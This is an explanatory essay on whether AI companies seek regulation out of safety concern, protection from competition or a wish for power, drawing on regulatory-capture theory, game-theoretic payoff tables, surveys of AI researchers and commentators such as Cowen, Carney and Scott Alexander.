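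The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety campaigners outside the companies as the Baptists. It says many of them are undoubtedly sincere and that it would be unfair to accuse them of trying to capture regulators. In its account, they draw lawmakers' attention to the dangers of AI, and the established companies then use their expertise to shape the rules that follow. The companies might define legal categories of developer so that most of the cost falls on others. The institute adds that entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market have less representation in the political process.

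The institute gives two reasons why AI companies would want this. Some expect regulation anyway and want to avoid a harsher version. The second reason, which the institute thinks matters more, is competition. It reports that five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. Companies under such pressure have a strong reason to seek protection from competition.

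Neither account shows that a particular rule would meet the condition for profit. Yandle's article doesn't estimate what a licence would cost OpenAI or its competitors, and whether compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, as the institute claims, depends on how the rule is written. A rule that applied only to the largest developers would resemble the last row of the table, in which the large company loses. Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro, writing for Econlib, are more certain about Altman's purpose and describe a licence as a way for OpenAI to keep its profits without costly innovation, but they too infer his motive from what OpenAI would gain.

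The institute's preferred alternative is private governance, in which insurers and voluntary standards bodies compete to set the rules. It believes this competition would reduce the danger of capture. But private arrangements can also exclude competitors. Salop and Scheffman discuss the case of Klor's, a shop whose larger competitor allegedly persuaded suppliers, without any help from the government, to stop selling to it.

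### The label proves little without the details

Almost any rule profits someone, if only the garages or auditors that check whether companies follow it. Yandle wrote of bootleggers and Baptists that "they are everywhere", and *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by an economist who worked in several administrations, describes the phenomenon as universal. If a critic can find a bootlegger behind every rule, finding one behind a particular rule is no evidence that the rule is bad or that the company asking for it is insincere.

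People also profit when a rule fails. The investor Marc Andreessen compared calls for AI regulation to the campaign for Prohibition, with its true believers and its gangsters, according to Fortune (2023). His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups, which may do better without the rules he opposes, so the same comparison could apply to his side even if he is right about those rules.

The best reply to this objection is that the theory predicts the form of a rule as well as its supporters. Yandle lists several features that suggest bootleggers were involved:

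- The rule names a technology that companies must use, instead of a result that they must achieve. A company that already uses the technology, or owns the patent, then has an advantage over one that finds a cheaper method.
- New plants face stricter requirements than old ones.
- A grandfather clause exempts companies that are already operating.
- New facilities have to go through a special review.

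A tax on emissions, for example, has none of these features, and Yandle doubts that any company has ever lobbied for one. For AI, one could ask whether a licence would exempt models already on sale, and whether it would require a particular method of testing or only a safe result. One could also look at how a company's share price moved on news of a rule, to see whether investors expected the company to profit.

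The features are only clues, because each can have an innocent explanation. Fitting new equipment to an old factory may cost far more than including it in a new one, and inspectors can check that a device is installed more easily than they can measure what it achieves. The clues are stronger when lawmakers have rejected a cheaper way to reach the same goal. Yandle's favourite example is the American Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulfur from smoke. Even plants burning low-sulfur coal from western states had to install them, so they gained much less from buying the cleaner fuel. Most environmental groups welcomed the law, and so did interests tied to the high-sulfur coal mines of the East.

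## Why a company worried about safety might ask for the same rule

A company that only wanted to reduce a danger might ask for the same rule as a company looking for profit. It could need a law because its competitors would take its customers if it slowed down alone, or because buyers couldn't tell its product from a less safe one.

### A race that both companies would like to stop

Suppose two companies are developing the same risky technology, and each can work carefully or fast. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 8. If both are fast, accidents and public anger leave each with 4. If only one is fast, it wins most of the customers and gets 10, while the careful one gets 2.

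Each company does better by going fast, whatever the other does. It gets 10 instead of 8 against a careful competitor, and 4 instead of 2 against a fast one. So both go fast and get 4, although both would prefer the 8 they would get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the government fines any company that goes fast, and the fine costs it 3.

| A company's choice | Payoff if the other is careful | Payoff if the other is fast and pays no fine or a fine |
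|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 2 |
| Fast, no fine | 10 | 4 |
| Fast, fined 3 | 7 | 1 |

Being careful now pays better in both columns. Each company gets 8, and nobody pays the fine.

A fine of 1 would be too small to change either company's choice. Both would still go fast, and each would end up with 3 instead of 4. A fine of 3 on only one company would make that company slow down while its competitor raced ahead, and its payoff would fall from 4 to 2. A company caught in such a race therefore has a reason to ask for a strict rule that binds everyone, and to oppose a rule that is mild or binds it alone.

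Many people who work in AI describe their situation this way. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The Trump administration uses the same reasoning to oppose a slowdown, arguing that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If that is right, an American law would be like the fine on only one company.

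Companies can sometimes escape the race without a law. If they expect to face the same choice many times, each can threaten to go fast permanently if the other ever does. A company that goes fast then gains 2 once and loses 4 in every later round. The threat works if each company values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. But each has to be able to see what the other is doing, and the threat fails if one round can decide the race permanently. The employees wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace AI progress deliberately, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for a licence or any other barrier to entry.

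The companies in this game count only their own payoffs, so a company can want the rule without caring about anyone else. A company that subtracted 3 from its payoff for the harm its speed did to other people would slow down without any law. A company that keeps racing while it asks for a rule may care less than that. It may also believe that slowing down alone would protect nobody, because its competitor would build the same thing a few months later.

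### A cartel faces the same choice

The game also describes a cartel, which makes it awkward to use in a company's defence. In the previous section, two companies sold 20 units each and earned 400 dollars each, and a law limiting them to 15 units would have raised this to 450. Without the law, a company that kept to 15 units while the other sold 20 would earn 375 dollars, and the other would earn 500. Selling 20 earns a company more whatever the other does, so these companies also need someone to punish whichever of them sells more than 15.

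The output limit earns the two companies an extra 100 dollars but costs their customers 350. In the safety race, people who might be hurt in an accident are safer when both companies are careful, although customers may have to wait longer for the product. Whether the public gains overall depends on how likely and how bad the accidents are.

A limit on the pace of AI development could give everyone more time to find dangerous faults and also spare the leading companies some of the cost of competing.

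### Buyers who cannot judge quality

A careful company may also want a law because its customers can't see that it is careful. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof explained what can go wrong in such a market, using the example of used cars, which sellers know more about than buyers do.

Suppose half the makers of a device produce a safe version, which costs 75 dollars to make and is worth 100 to a buyer. The other half produce an unsafe version, which costs 30 and is worth 40. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they will pay at most the average value, 70 dollars. That doesn't cover the cost of a safe device, so its makers leave the market. Buyers then realise that only unsafe devices remain and pay no more than 40.

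If a law bans the unsafe device, buyers will pay up to 100 dollars for a device. At a price of 90 dollars, the makers of safe devices earn 15 dollars on each one and buyers gain 10. The law removes competitors and raises the price, just as a protective rule would, yet it leaves buyers better off.

A company can also earn trust without a law, through a guarantee or a well-known brand, both of which Akerlof discussed. These work less well when the failure people fear is rare and catastrophic, since buyers may never see which company is safer and a guarantee may not cover the damage. One company's accident can also make people afraid of the whole industry. In the 1920s, American aviation companies supported federal safety rules partly because the public was afraid to fly.

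Akerlof counted licensing, including that of barbers, among the institutions that reduce doubts about quality. George Stigler used barbers as evidence that occupations seek licences to keep newcomers out. Both can be right, because a licence can reassure customers and restrict entry at the same time.

In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland found that a minimum standard may or may not benefit the public. It is more likely to do so where buyers care a lot about quality and improving it costs little. He also warned that an industry allowed to set its own standard could make it too strict or too lax, though he saw more reason to expect it to be too strict.

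Suppose a third kind of device, a plainer version, costs 50 dollars to make and is worth 70 to buyers. If the plain and safest versions are equally common and the standard allows both, buyers will pay up to 85 dollars. If it allows only the safest version, they will pay up to 100. The makers of the safest version would therefore like to exclude the plain one as well, although each plain device creates 20 dollars of value. An industry that sincerely wants to be trusted may still set the standard too high.

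Michael Metzger re-examined Leland's theory in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission. He agreed that the lemons problem is common in markets where buyers can't judge quality, but he argued that it was not enough to justify minimum standards or licences. Some of Leland's conclusions depend on the assumption that better sellers have better opportunities elsewhere and so leave first when prices fall. When Metzger assumed the opposite, the market did not generally supply too little quality, and licensing was not always desirable.

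### Alexander's case against a corporate plot

Both arguments assume that the company believes in the danger. Some critics of the AI companies think the leaders don't, and that their warnings are a sales pitch, a distraction from present harms or an excuse for rules that would shut out competitors. The writer Scott Alexander calls all of these explanations "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

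On the first point he names several people who gave up money or a position. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him 2 million dollars in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon has written that the warnings are not a marketing stunt, and that he hears executives express fears in private that they tone down for the press. This is one person's account, but Coxon left in protest at his former employers' conduct, so he has little reason to make them look sincere.

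Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI. He says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but that isn't quite true of Hinton, who worked at Google until he left in 2023 to warn about the technology. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

For the second point, Alexander starts with Dario Amodei, who took part in a long debate in October 2013 about the risk that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. This was before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. In a 2017 podcast interview, when he worked at OpenAI, Amodei said he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would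 eventually work with an international body. Hedley later recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

These records are good evidence that Amodei did not invent his fear when a rule became convenient. They also show him describing the race, and wanting companies to cooperate, when he had no company of his own to protect. They are less useful for judging the other AI leaders, whose histories differ.

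There is a simple argument for the third point. A company that wants a barrier to entry could ask for one by talking about fraud or privacy. Telling the world that its product might kill everyone could frighten customers and lead governments to ban the product. A ban would hurt the company more than unregulated competition does. But companies make bad bets, and the audit example in the previous section showed how easy it is to misjudge whether a rule will be profitable. A company could therefore still use such warnings to seek a barrier to entry, though that is less likely than a plan that makes sense.

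### What AI researchers say about the danger

Alexander's figures on outside opinion come from a survey led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. He reports that 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, responded to the 2024 round. All had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About 72 percent wanted AI safety research to be given higher priority.

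Results in the 2023 round were similar but somewhat lower. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 percent put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more.

Only 15 percent of those invited in 2023 took part, so worried researchers could have been overrepresented. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace wrote, gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, and the organisers paid people to respond. Among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate was 5 percent, the same as for the whole group. The medians for respondents from industry and from universities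 were both at least 5 percent. That supports Alexander's claim that concern is common outside the companies, though it doesn't show that the two groups are equally concerned.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the way the 2023 survey framed its extinction question. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, also object to asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe, because it treats them as able to predict the future and leaves no room for other worries. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked researchers to say in their own words what one thing worried them most about AI. The whole survey received 4,260 usable responses, 77 percent of them from people in universities or research organisations.

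Only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named the problem of keeping AI under control or in line with human values. Malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent) and misinformation (9 percent) came up more often, and 87 percent thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

The two surveys can both be accurate. A researcher asked for a number may put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still spend more time worrying about fake news. But someone who took that 5 percent as a serious forecast would probably rank extinction first, so the answers in the Grace survey may be looser guesses than they look. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues also had a lower response rate, which they calculated as 7.6 percent and AI Impacts calculated as 4 percent.

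Both surveys are from 2024 or earlier, and opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

Together these results make it hard to argue that the companies invented the fear. They are weaker evidence about why a company asks for a particular rule, because a company can support a rule out of self-interest without having invented the concern behind it, like the bootleggers in Yandle's account.

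### Sincere people with something to gain

A person can believe in a danger and also profit from the rule against it, and that belief may even be why they started the company that profits. In 2015, people who thought AI would never amount to much had little reason to found an AI company, while those who thought it might become both powerful and dangerous had a reason to want careful people to build it first.

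Alexander writes in *Against SURA* (2026) that until about 2023 most people in the AI safety community thought a global pause was unlikely. They therefore planned for safety-minded companies to be ahead and to use their lead to research how to make AI safe before others caught up. He still thinks this is the best plan if a global pause proves impossible.

On this view, the same cause can lead a founder to give an early warning and later make a fortune. Amodei's record from 2013 is therefore strong evidence against the idea that he is pretending, but it fits the safety explanation no better than it fits Cowen's idea that each founder sincerely wants his own company to win.

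In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the plan itself. He compares it with the openly nationalist case for American dominance in AI. He thinks the two plans amount to the same thing despite their very different tone, because in both the good side has to build powerful AI quickly before the bad side does. If he is right, outsiders gain little from knowing that a company's leaders are sincere, since they would see the same race either way.

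In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026), the journalist Judd Legum judges the companies by their conduct. He calls the remedies Amodei proposed in September "relatively toothless" and sees no substantive sign that Anthropic is reining in its model development. That is what one would expect from an insincere company, but in the safety race a sincere company also goes fast until a rule binds its competitors.

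### Reverse regulatory capture

Companies that oppose a rule can benefit from suspicion of the companies that ask for it. Some writers on AI policy call it "reverse regulatory capture" when opponents of a rule warn of regulatory capture to defeat it. The accusation works because many people distrust large companies, and it lets an opponent with money at stake speak for small businesses and the public.

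A rule's opponents may have reason to spend more than its supporters. In the safety test example, the small company lost more from the rule than the large one gained, so it could pay for a campaign calling the rule regulatory capture even if the tests prevented far more harm than they cost. A large company that would lose from a rule can likewise campaign against it by talking about the burden on start-ups.

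Knowing who would gain doesn't show who is right, so the two sides can accuse each other of capture and reverse capture indefinitely. Someone who doubts the motives of companies that ask for rules has equal reason to doubt those of companies that fight them.

An accusation of capture is more useful when it gives details that someone can check. In July 2026 Sam Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would certify companies and safety standards, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Critics feared capture because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through complex certification, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. Whether the critics are right depends on what certification would cost and which developers would need it.

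## Tabarrok, Cowen and Carney on the AI companies

Critics suspect Dario Amodei, like Altman, of regulatory capture. The investor David Sacks has repeatedly made the charge. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks argues that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and from open-source models that anyone can download and run. Another critic in the same article complains that Amodei's warnings have turned the public against AI and added to the opposition to new data centres. Anthropic needs data centres too, so if that critic is right, using fear to win rules also harms Anthropic.

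In September 2026 three writers who often criticise regulation concluded that "capture" was the wrong word for what the AI companies were doing. Alex Tabarrok and Tyler Cowen are economists at George Mason University who write the blog Marginal Revolution together, and Timothy Carney is a columnist at the Washington Examiner. Carney rejects the word for a different reason from Cowen, and still calls the companies' conduct "regulatory robbery".

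### Controlling the enforcers

Tabarrok, who with Nathan Goldschlag studied whether regulation explains the decline in new American companies, called his post *What Regulatory Capture Actually Looks Like*. Cowen replied on 17 September that he agreed the standard model of capture does not apply to the AI companies, but thought Tabarrok had neglected a better one. Cowen did not repeat Tabarrok's reasons, though Tabarrok's title suggests that he compared the AI companies with clearer cases of capture.

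In the standard model, agencies come to serve the firms they regulate. The columnist Erick Erickson explains in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) that a company unable to repeal a law takes control of the people who enforce it. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board.

The AI companies cannot yet have captured a dedicated regulator in this narrow sense, because the United States has no agency that regulates only AI. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout lists such an agency among the companies' requests. They may hope to control it one day.

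The narrow sense leaves out much of what Stigler described. He used the same board as an example of control over entry. Its refusals to admit new airlines are consistent with the airlines having taken the board over after Congress created it, or having wanted it from the start. ProMarket (2021) suggests that Stigler was thinking of whole systems of rules. In trucking, that meant the weight limits and the rules about which freight a truck could carry, who could drive it and for how long. An industry can benefit from such a system without controlling the officials who run it.

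### Power instead of money

Cowen's alternative explanation is based on what the companies' leaders want. His evidence comes mainly from a review copy of *The AGI Chronicles*, a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose about the race to build superintelligent AI. Cowen takes its major theme to be the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, each of whom believes the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI.

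Cowen believes the AI companies' leaders when they say they worry about safety, since each thinks the world would be better off if his own company won, but he thinks they worry even more about losing. He calls them selfish "along the metric of power", by which he means they want the ability to achieve things, not necessarily to coerce anyone. On this view, influence over a regulator matters little compared with winning in the market. Cowen adds that people who cite the leaders as authorities on AI should also accept what he takes to be their main lesson, that who gets the technology matters most.

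Cowen plays down money as a motive because each of the three men already has plenty. That is a fair point about the men, but their companies still have bills to pay. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needs AI to remain an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, unless its revenue keeps accelerating. A company that runs short of money can't buy the chips it needs to win, so even a leader who wants only power has to care about profit.

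A company's need for money and its leader's wish for power can still lead to different requests. If the government introduced an expensive licence for AI developers that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could afford but start-ups could not, it would protect Anthropic's revenue without bringing the company closer to beating OpenAI. Amodei has a strong reason to ask for such a licence if Doescher is right, but he has less reason if Cowen is right, and would prefer a rule that held back his closest rivals. Sacks avoids this difficulty by assuming that only Anthropic could easily comply, but Google and OpenAI probably could too.

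Public choice economists treat power as a motive in politics. Peltzman's politician maximizes his majority rather than his income. Cowen extends the idea to chief executives, with the complication that each of them thinks his own victory would be good for everyone. Whether that counts as self-interest depends on how broadly the term is defined. If self-interest means wanting anything, it covers a campaigner who gives up her salary to prevent accidents, and it no longer explains why companies ask for one rule and not another. The narrower meaning, a gain in profit or position at other people's expense, fits a leader who wants his rivals to slow down so that he can win. It fits him even if he means well, because the rule imposes the same costs on the start-up it shuts out.

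Cowen is not alarmed. He sees "a lot of competition and a lot of ego", which reminds him of Adam Smith, and he hopes the leading companies, including Meta and Google, will roughly tie for first place in a competitive market. But Smith also warned, in *The Wealth of Nations*, that people in the same trade seldom meet without plotting against the public or finding a way to raise prices. If the companies agreed to slow down, they might also tie for first place, but without the competition Cowen hopes for.

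### Writing the rules

In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, published on 21 September, Carney (2026) argues that the industry has no need to capture anything, because "Big Business has custody, as the father of the regulations". Erickson describes a company that dislikes a law at first and gets control of it later, whereas Carney thinks the rule belongs to the companies from the beginning. Although he rejects the word "capture", his view is close to that of Stigler, who thought that industries often acquire their regulation from the start.

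Other writers describe much the same thing and call it capture. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites the policy analyst Adam Thierer's observation that established AI companies often write regulation themselves, and calls the result a textbook case of capture. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* applies the word to a dominant company that shapes the regulatory process until it protects incumbents, and suggests that Amodei might achieve this. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, use it to mean interference by the AI industry in which governments are complicit.

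Carney's dispute with these writers is mostly about a word. He disagrees more deeply with Cowen, who thinks the companies' leaders are mainly trying to win in the market, while Carney thinks their goal is the rules themselves. Both could be partly right, because a leader who sincerely wants his company to win might also have his staff draft the law.

The choice of word still affects which remedies people look for. If companies control an agency, the government can bar officials from taking jobs with the companies they supervised. That would do little about a law the companies had drafted before the agency existed. For that, legislators would need their own experts and would need to hear from the developers the law might exclude. If Cowen is right, neither remedy would change the race much.

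To show that Carney is right about a particular rule, one would have to establish that the companies wrote it, which for a law means comparing the final text with the drafts they sent in. Carney's image also fits some requests better than others. Besides the new regulator, Teachout lists preemption of state laws and immunity from the laws against collusion, both of which would free the companies from existing rules. She thinks the requests all detach AI regulation from the law.

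One would also have to show that the public loses, since a company could draft a good rule. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare, though they accept that industry participation is an important part of making policy. To apply their definition, one has to say what the rule would have looked like without the company's influence, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will give different answers.

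Capture theorists blamed established radio broadcasters for the government's decision not to open more frequencies to broadcasting. According to The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, many others also opposed the expansion. Radio engineers worried about interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs didn't want to lose frequencies to commercial stations. The broadcasters themselves were split over the expansion, and some were its strongest supporters. The reviewer thinks the capture theorists overlooked evidence that was easy to find.

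### What would count against Cowen's model

Cowen says the variable to watch is compute, the computing power that companies need to train and run AI. He notes that the race to invest in it was intensifying even as the leaders talked about a pause. He thinks a theory that can't explain this spending is failing.

His model can explain it, but so can the other explanations. A company that only wants profit buys compute to serve more customers. A company that sincerely wants a slowdown may keep buying until a law binds its competitors. Total spending also responds slowly to a change in plans, because companies commit to data centres long before they can use them. A company could stop training more powerful models and still need more compute for its existing customers. New orders for training compute would be more informative, if companies published them.

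A cut in spending would be better evidence. If a leader who could still raise money cut back on compute while his rivals kept buying, that would be hard to explain with Cowen's model.

The rules that leaders support can also test the model. Suppose, for example, that a leader rates the future at 100 if his company wins the race, 40 if a rival wins, and 0 if there is a catastrophe. He thinks racing has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that if it doesn't, his company has an even chance of winning. The average of 100 and 40 is 70, so racing is worth 0.8 × 70, or 56.

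Suppose a slowdown would cut the risk of catastrophe to 10 percent. If his chance of winning stays the same, the slowdown is worth 63 to him and he asks for it. If it lets his rivals catch up and his chance falls to 25 percent, it is worth only 49.5 and he opposes it. The table compares him with two other leaders. One cares only about avoiding catastrophe and rates the future at 100 whoever wins. The other cares only about winning and rates a rival's victory at 0.

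| What the leader cares about | Racing | Slowdown, 50% chance of winning | Slowdown, 25% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning and safety | 56 | 63 | 49.5 |
| Safety only | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Winning only | 40 | 45 | 22.5 |

All three leaders want a slowdown that leaves everyone's position in the race unchanged, since nobody wins if there is a catastrophe. The four laboratory leaders could all have endorsed a slower pace in September for this reason, so their agreement is poor evidence about their motives. Only the leader who cares solely about safety would support a slowdown that halved his chance of winning.

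A company's position in the race also matters. Suppose a company leader who cares about both winning and safety has a 10 percent chance of winning. Racing is worth 36.8 to him, but a slowdown that raised his chance to 25 percent would be worth 49.5. Cowen's model therefore suggests that leaders will change their minds about the same rule as their companies move ahead or fall behind. If a leader kept asking for a slowdown that would clearly make his company lose first place, that would be evidence against the model.

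Helping a rival win would be even stronger evidence. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A leader who kept that promise would be acting contrary to Cowen's model.

Even then, someone could defend the model by saying the leader was building a reputation that would bring him more power later. Peltzman's model has the same weakness. To test Cowen's model fairly, someone would have to record which companies were ahead, and whom a proposed rule would help, before the companies' leaders took a position on it.

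Such a test still wouldn't show whether the leaders are sincere. In the example, the leader who cares about both winning and safety accepts a slowdown as long as his chance of winning stays above about 37 percent, while the one who cares only about winning needs about 44 percent. Outsiders can't estimate a company's chances precisely enough to tell these two apart, so the evidence for Cowen's claim that the leaders also mean well has to come from what they said and did in private. Cowen finds that kind of evidence in Roose's book.

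## Which observations would tell the explanations apart

On 2 December 2026, two Axios journalists wrote that the AI companies were "begging" for limits because they did not trust themselves or each other to control what they were building. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted them and added that perhaps the companies just wanted to block new competitors. The request fits both explanations, and an observation helps to choose between them only if it is more likely under one than under the other.

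| What to look at | Protection | Safety | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company asks | When rivals gain ground, or lawmakers are about to act anyway | When people learn that the danger is greater than they thought | When a rule would keep or improve its place in the race |
| Whom the rule covers | Everyone, with the heaviest cost on small rivals and newcomers | Whoever creates the danger, including the company itself | Its closest rivals above all |
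| A rule that binds only the company | Opposes it | Usually opposes it | Opposes it |
| Costs before any law | Only those that a law would later repay | Some, until careless rivals start to overtake it | Some, if they don't slow it down |
| What it says in private | Talks about market share and competitors' costs | Talks about the danger, as in public | Talks about the danger and about rivals it can't trust |
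| Small rivals | Object | Object if they have to pay | Care little |
| Share prices on news of the rule | Its own rise, and rivals' often fall | Could rise or fall | Could rise or fall |
| After its advantage has gone | Loses interest | Still wants the rule while the danger lasts | Changes its mind as its place in the race changes |

All three explanations predict that a company will oppose a rule that applies only to it. In the earlier examples, a safety test for only the large company cut its profit from 400 to 324 dollars, and a fine on only one racing company cut its payoff from 4 to 2. Refusing such a rule is therefore no evidence of a company's motive. Accepting one would be strong evidence against the protection explanation, but even sincere companies will rarely do so.

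### Timing counts when the danger stays the same

A company may ask for a rule the week after an accident whether it wants safety or protection from competition. The timing of a request is more informative when the company's interest changes but the danger does not.

The end of a patent can help tell the explanations apart, because it lets competitors sell cheaper copies of a product without making the product any more dangerous. In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for failing to ban a pesticide that Syngenta had once patented and sold alone. Perlman (2019), in *For Safety or Profit?*, explains that a ban on an old product makes room for the company's newer, patented and more expensive one.

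Rebecca Perlman, a political scientist, tested whether the case was typical by studying changes between 1996 and 2015 in American limits on pesticide residue on food. Companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes, even after she accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics, according to Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019). Companies also lobbied for stricter limits on their own less profitable products. She also found from congressional testimony that innovative companies had earlier sought pesticide rules that made it easier to remove generic competition.

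This is strong evidence for protection, because money still mattered after Perlman allowed for the danger. Part of the effect may have an innocent explanation. A ban costs farmers less once a good replacement exists, so a careful company might wait for one before asking for a ban. The main safety characteristics may also leave out some of what worried the companies. But the companies supply data to the regulator, and Perlman thinks they may provide or withhold it strategically, so their interest can also affect how dangerous a product appears.

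A company's request for regulation would support the safety explanation if it came when the danger had become clearer and the rule would hurt the company. For example, a company might find a fault in its best-selling product that its competitors' products don't share, and ask for a rule that would keep the product off the market until the fault is fixed.

### Costs that a law would repay

Critics often ask why a company that wants a safety rule doesn't start following it now. A company that does may be sincere, or it may be making an investment. In the model in *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*, a polluting company buys clean technology, then successfully lobbies for strict rules that shift customers to it from a rival that hasn't made the investment.

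Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* makes a similar argument about climate policy. Limits on carbon emissions raise costs across an industry but move market share to the companies that can adapt most cheaply. That could explain why companies in the same industry disagree about such limits. Alcoa, an aluminium producer, supported climate legislation, while its competitor Noranda threatened to move to Mexico if a 2009 bill to limit emissions became law.

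A company gives better evidence that it cares about safety when it accepts a cost that no law would repay, such as delaying a profitable product or giving competitors its safety research for free. Its behavior after lawmakers reject a proposed rule is also evidence. A company that had only been preparing for the rule would go back to cheaper methods if it could, though one that has already built a cleaner factory may have no reason to.

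Past spending also makes it harder to interpret a company's continued support. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noted that large companies no longer sought changes to American limits on workplace cotton dust once they had met them. He presumed that the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reply that a rule can also last because of inertia, because American institutions make laws hard to change, or because the public likes it. It would be more telling if a company turned against a rule it had asked for just as its advantage from the rule disappeared.

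### Rivals, investors and private words

Small rivals will object to an expensive rule whatever the motive of the large company that asked for it, so a legislator could learn more by proposing to exempt small companies. A large company that wanted a barrier to entry should then lose interest in the rule, while one that wanted safety should still support it. But if small companies can do as much harm as large ones, a sincere company would oppose the exemption too, so the legislator also has to know how much of the danger comes from small companies.

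Investors have money at stake in judging who will gain from a rule, so share prices can help tell the explanations apart. An event study measures how share prices moved, relative to the whole market, when news of a rule arrived. If a rule benefits a company by raising its rivals' costs, the company's shares should rise and the rivals' should fall. If all the companies' shares rise, the rule may be ending a dangerous race or helping the companies keep prices up. Share prices cannot separate those two cases because the companies gain in both. In the earlier examples, each racing company went from 4 to 8 when a rule slowed both, and each company under an output limit went from 400 to 450 dollars.

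Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2024) show that investors react to this kind of news. They found that shares of US-listed companies lobbying against climate rules fell around events that made such rules look more likely. In an earlier version, they reported that these shares rose when the 2009 emissions bill failed. The same companies generally earned higher returns, probably because investors wanted compensation for the risk of regulation, so an event study has to focus on the days when news arrived.

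Private statements are the most direct evidence of motive, but the speaker may be trying to persuade a private audience. A manager who fears an accident may tell the board that a rule would hurt competitors, because the board cares about profit. Private statements also don't show what happened later. Carpenter and Moss make this point about a much-quoted 1892 letter in which a railroad lawyer predicted that the industry's regulator would come to share its views.

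### Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, both of Harvard University, edited their book because they thought that scholars and journalists diagnosed capture too easily. They define it as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. A claim of capture should therefore do three things:

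- Define the public interest in a way that someone could show to be mistaken.
- Show that the policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry acted on purpose to bring this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

An industry's motive for wanting a rule may be a reason to suspect it of causing the rule, but neither the motive nor a benefit from the rule proves that it did. The economist Roger Noll warned that anyone who looks for a rule's winners is almost certain to find them.

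Stigler proposed inferring a rule's intended effects from its actual ones. The economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas later found that workplace safety and environmental rules burdened small firms and firms in the American South more heavily, and they called this "predation". Carpenter and Moss consider that label a large inference from a correlation. Carpenter adds in the chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that decisions can match an industry's wishes because the industry's interest and the public's sometimes coincide.

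Capture claims often lack proof of action and intent. Carpenter and Moss think American control of airline entry comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they find these hard to prove. When a company publicly asks for regulation, the action is obvious, and it is harder to show that the rule is bad for the public and that the company knew it. If a company sincerely asks for a rule that turns out to be harmful, Carpenter and Moss's definition counts this as a mistake and not capture.

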